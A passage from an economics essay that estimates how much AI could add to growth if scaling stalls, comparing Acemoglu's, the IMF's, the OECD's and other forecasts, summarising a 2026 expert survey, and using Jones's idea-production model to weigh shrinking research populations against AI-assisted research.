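If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and AI halves its cost, for example, the economy can produce the same as before with 1% fewer resources. Acemoglu started with about 20% of the economy's tasks, which studies suggested AI could help with. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. He expected labour costs on those tasks to fall by 27%. Since labour made up about 57% of the total cost, the overall saving was 15.4%:

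$$0.046 \times 0.154 \approx 0.71\%.$$

The estimated gain is for the full ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with early language models, so the estimate is now mainly a record of what AI seemed able to do at the time. If companies could profitably use AI for all of the original 20% of tasks, and saved twice as much on each, the same formula would give a gain of 6.2%.

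Later estimates are mostly higher. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises several, including those by Aghion and Bunel, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, and from the Penn Wharton Budget Model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* gives the IMF's range, and Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) gives the OECD's latest estimate. These estimates use slightly different measures of productivity or growth, so they are only roughly comparable.

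| Estimate | Points added per year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | About 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6% |
| OECD, December 2026 | 0.2–0.6 | 2–6% |
| IMF | 0.1–0.8 | 1–8% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5–1.3 | 5–14% |

Aghion and Bunel used a list of tasks that GPT-4 could do with some extra software, so even their estimate leaves out most of what AI has learned to do since. If scaling failed now, the upper half of the table would probably be too low. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate with a much larger one, growth of up to 18% a year in the economist Anton Korinek's scenarios. That figure depends on AI that can replace workers generally, so it would no longer apply if scaling failed.

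All of these boosts to growth are temporary. Once companies everywhere use AI as well as they can, the economy stays more productive, but AI stops adding to growth. Adoption could also take much longer than ten years. If AI spread as slowly as electricity, a 14% gain could take three decades and add only about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year.

Companies could use existing AI more than they do. The OECD found, according to Xinhua, that fewer than 10% of people use AI intensively at work every day, and that most companies with AI haven't reorganised around it. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the American industries most exposed to AI, but those industries were already ahead before the AI boom. A halt in progress might make adoption easier, because companies could redesign their work without worrying that the next model would make the design obsolete.

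### What forecasters expect if progress is slow

Karger and colleagues come closest to asking how fast the economy would grow if scaling failed. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast American economic growth under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

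In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, does half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI does almost all five-day software jobs, and self-driving taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can do years of research in days or months.

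The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth. The last column is their overall forecast, without assuming any scenario.

| Group | Slow, 2025–2029 | Slow, 2045–2049 | Moderate, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2045–2049 | Overall, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.3% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

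Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 45%. The AI described in the scenario is already close to that of late 2026, at least in programming, so the scenario resembles a world in which scaling stopped about now. That is much milder than what many respondents probably pictured when they heard "slow".

The scenarios don't exactly match a failure of scaling, because they describe AI only up to 2030. Someone forecasting growth for the late 2040s could assume that progress had picked up again after 2030. If it never did, growth would probably be lower than the table suggests. Karger and colleagues compare two other long-run forecasts, which put American growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%. A range of 1.3% to 2% therefore seems sensible for the United States if AI stays about as capable as it is now.

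In the rapid scenario, where AI beats people at most tasks, the economists expected growth to rise to only 3.5% a year. At that rate the economy becomes 2.4 times as large in 25 years, compared with 1.6 times at 2%. On their view, a failure of scaling would greatly reduce income over time, but they didn't expect explosive growth even if scaling succeeded. The median economist gave a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the rapid scenario, and some AI professionals expected growth above 10%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

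Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location changed the growth forecasts little, but people willing to spend a day on such a survey may be unusual in other ways that the adjustment can't correct for.

### When research stops growing

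Over the rest of the century, the growth model from the previous section gives a bleaker forecast. In that model, technology settles at a steady growth rate of

$$g = \frac{n}{\beta},$$

where $n$ is now the growth rate of the number of researchers and $\beta$ again measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

If $\beta$ is 3.1, as estimated for the United States, and the effective number of researchers grows 4.3% a year, as it did from 1930 to 2014, technology improves by about 1.4% a year. Incomes grow somewhat faster because companies also add machines as technology improves.

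That growth in research can't continue indefinitely. It was much faster than population growth, so researchers became a growing share of the population. If their number had grown only as fast as a population growing 1% a year, the formula would give 0.3%.

The table shows what happens if technology is improving 1.4% a year at the end of 2026 and the growth of research then changes permanently.

| Researchers' growth per year | Technology in 2100, compared with 2026 | Growth of technology in 2100 | Growth in the very long run |
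|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.8 times | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1.8 times | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| None | 1.6 times | 0.3% | 0% |
| −1% | 1.5 times | 0.2% | 0% |

With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving forever, only more and more slowly. With a shrinking number it eventually stops. Charles Jones showed this in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). If the population shrinks at a constant rate, the number of years that people will ever spend on research is finite, and so is the number of ideas they find. If researchers decline at a rate $m$, technology can never exceed its present level by more than a factor of

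$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta g}{m}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a decline of 1% a year and the values above, this is 1.72. Living standards would level off while the population slowly disappeared, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

The world as a whole probably won't reach that stage this century. The United Nations' 2024 projections show world population rising from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling only slightly by 2100. But populations shrink much sooner in many of the countries that do the most research. In the same projections, China loses more than half its people by 2100. The row with no growth in researchers is therefore a more useful warning for this century than the Empty Planet.

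### Where more research could come from

Poorer countries could supply many more researchers. Most people with the ability to do research have never had the chance, because they grew up without good schools or in countries with few laboratories. If the number of researchers worldwide tripled steadily by 2100, technology would be about 1.9 times its 2026 level, compared with 1.6 times if the number stayed the same. This is a substantial gain, but the extra growth would end once poorer countries had caught up, and growth would then depend on population again.

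Better education has a similar limit. It can produce more researchers and make each one more productive, but every extra year of study takes a year out of a career of perhaps forty years. Improving bad schools is therefore more promising than making good degree programs longer.

AI might add more than either, even if it never becomes transformative. If existing AI doubled effective research and then stopped improving, technology would at first grow twice as fast. The boost would fade as ideas got harder to find, and the level of technology would end up about 1.25 times ($2^{1/3.1}$) what it would otherwise have been. With a tenfold increase in research, it would end up 2.1 times as high.

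For growth to continue, the contribution of AI has to keep rising. Cheaper chips could achieve this without better models, because companies could run more copies. Whether the extra copies would help depends on how well AI can stand in for people, which the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, so that more of one can make up fairly well for less of the other, and AI's share of research effort is a fifth. If the amount of AI grew 30% a year, total research effort would grow by

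$$1.3^{0.2} - 1 \approx 5\%$$

a year with no additional people. That is slightly faster than American research grew in the twentieth century, and technology could keep improving at its old rate for as long as chips kept getting cheaper.

The result is very different if people remain essential for some of the work. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, AI that did half of all research tasks infinitely well would raise research effort by only 35%, and eventually the level of technology by about 10%. Running more copies of the AI wouldn't help, because the remaining tasks, such as designing experiments or waiting for their results, would limit progress. Nobody has a reliable estimate of $\sigma$ for research. The recent AI proofs suggest that machines can do much of the work in mathematics, but a new drug still has to go through trials in patients.

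AI that can do part of research is therefore the best reason to doubt the bleak forecast. It would have to be useful enough in enough fields and keep getting cheaper, but it wouldn't have to be TAI. More researchers from poorer countries would also help, and could give the world several decades to find something better.

### How the kind of failure changes growth

If the inputs run short, investment could level off without collapsing. Demand for AI would still exceed supply, so companies could charge high prices and repay their loans. AI would spread more slowly because it cost more, but it would keep improving and doing more research. The forecast of stagnating technology applies least to this case, since a shortage mostly delays TAI.

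Flattening returns would be worse for the next few years, because investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres. The economy could plausibly start out as in Bloomberg's scenario, but with a longer pause in investment. Afterwards it would still get the one-off gains from existing AI, perhaps at lower prices because the data centres would have spare capacity. Growth over the rest of the century would depend on people and on how much research they could do with the tools they had.

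A missing ability need not cause a crash. AI could keep getting better at programming and mathematics, and companies might earn enough from those uses to keep investing. But the tasks it couldn't do would limit growth, like the bottlenecks in Jones and Tonetti's model. If AI lacked judgement about what to research, $\sigma$ would also stay low in research, the activity that matters most for long-run growth.

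### Less growth, less searching

Slow growth would make it harder to find a new paradigm. If the world economy grew 1% a year instead of 2%, its output in 2100 would be about half as large. AI research would also get about half as much money that year if its share of output were the same in both cases.

Slow growth would lower the chance of TAI less than that suggests, because the gap widens slowly. Suppose the hazard rate for TAI after scaling fails would be 1% a year with normal growth, and is proportional to research funding. The chance of TAI by 2100 would then be 52% with normal growth and 41% with slow growth. If investors instead immediately and permanently halved funding for AI research, the chance would fall to 31%.

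A loss of interest in AI would do more damage to AI progress than a weak economy would, because AI research is a small part of world output and even a slowly growing world could easily afford more of it. Skilled people may be harder to replace than money. If funding collapsed, experienced researchers would move to other fields and fewer students would replace them, so a later revival would have to start with people who had never trained a large model.

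However, countries with shrinking workforces will have trouble staffing hospitals, farms and factories, which will make machines that can do the work more valuable. That should attract some money to automation even if scaling fails, though much of it may go to robots for particular jobs instead of the search for a new AI paradigm.
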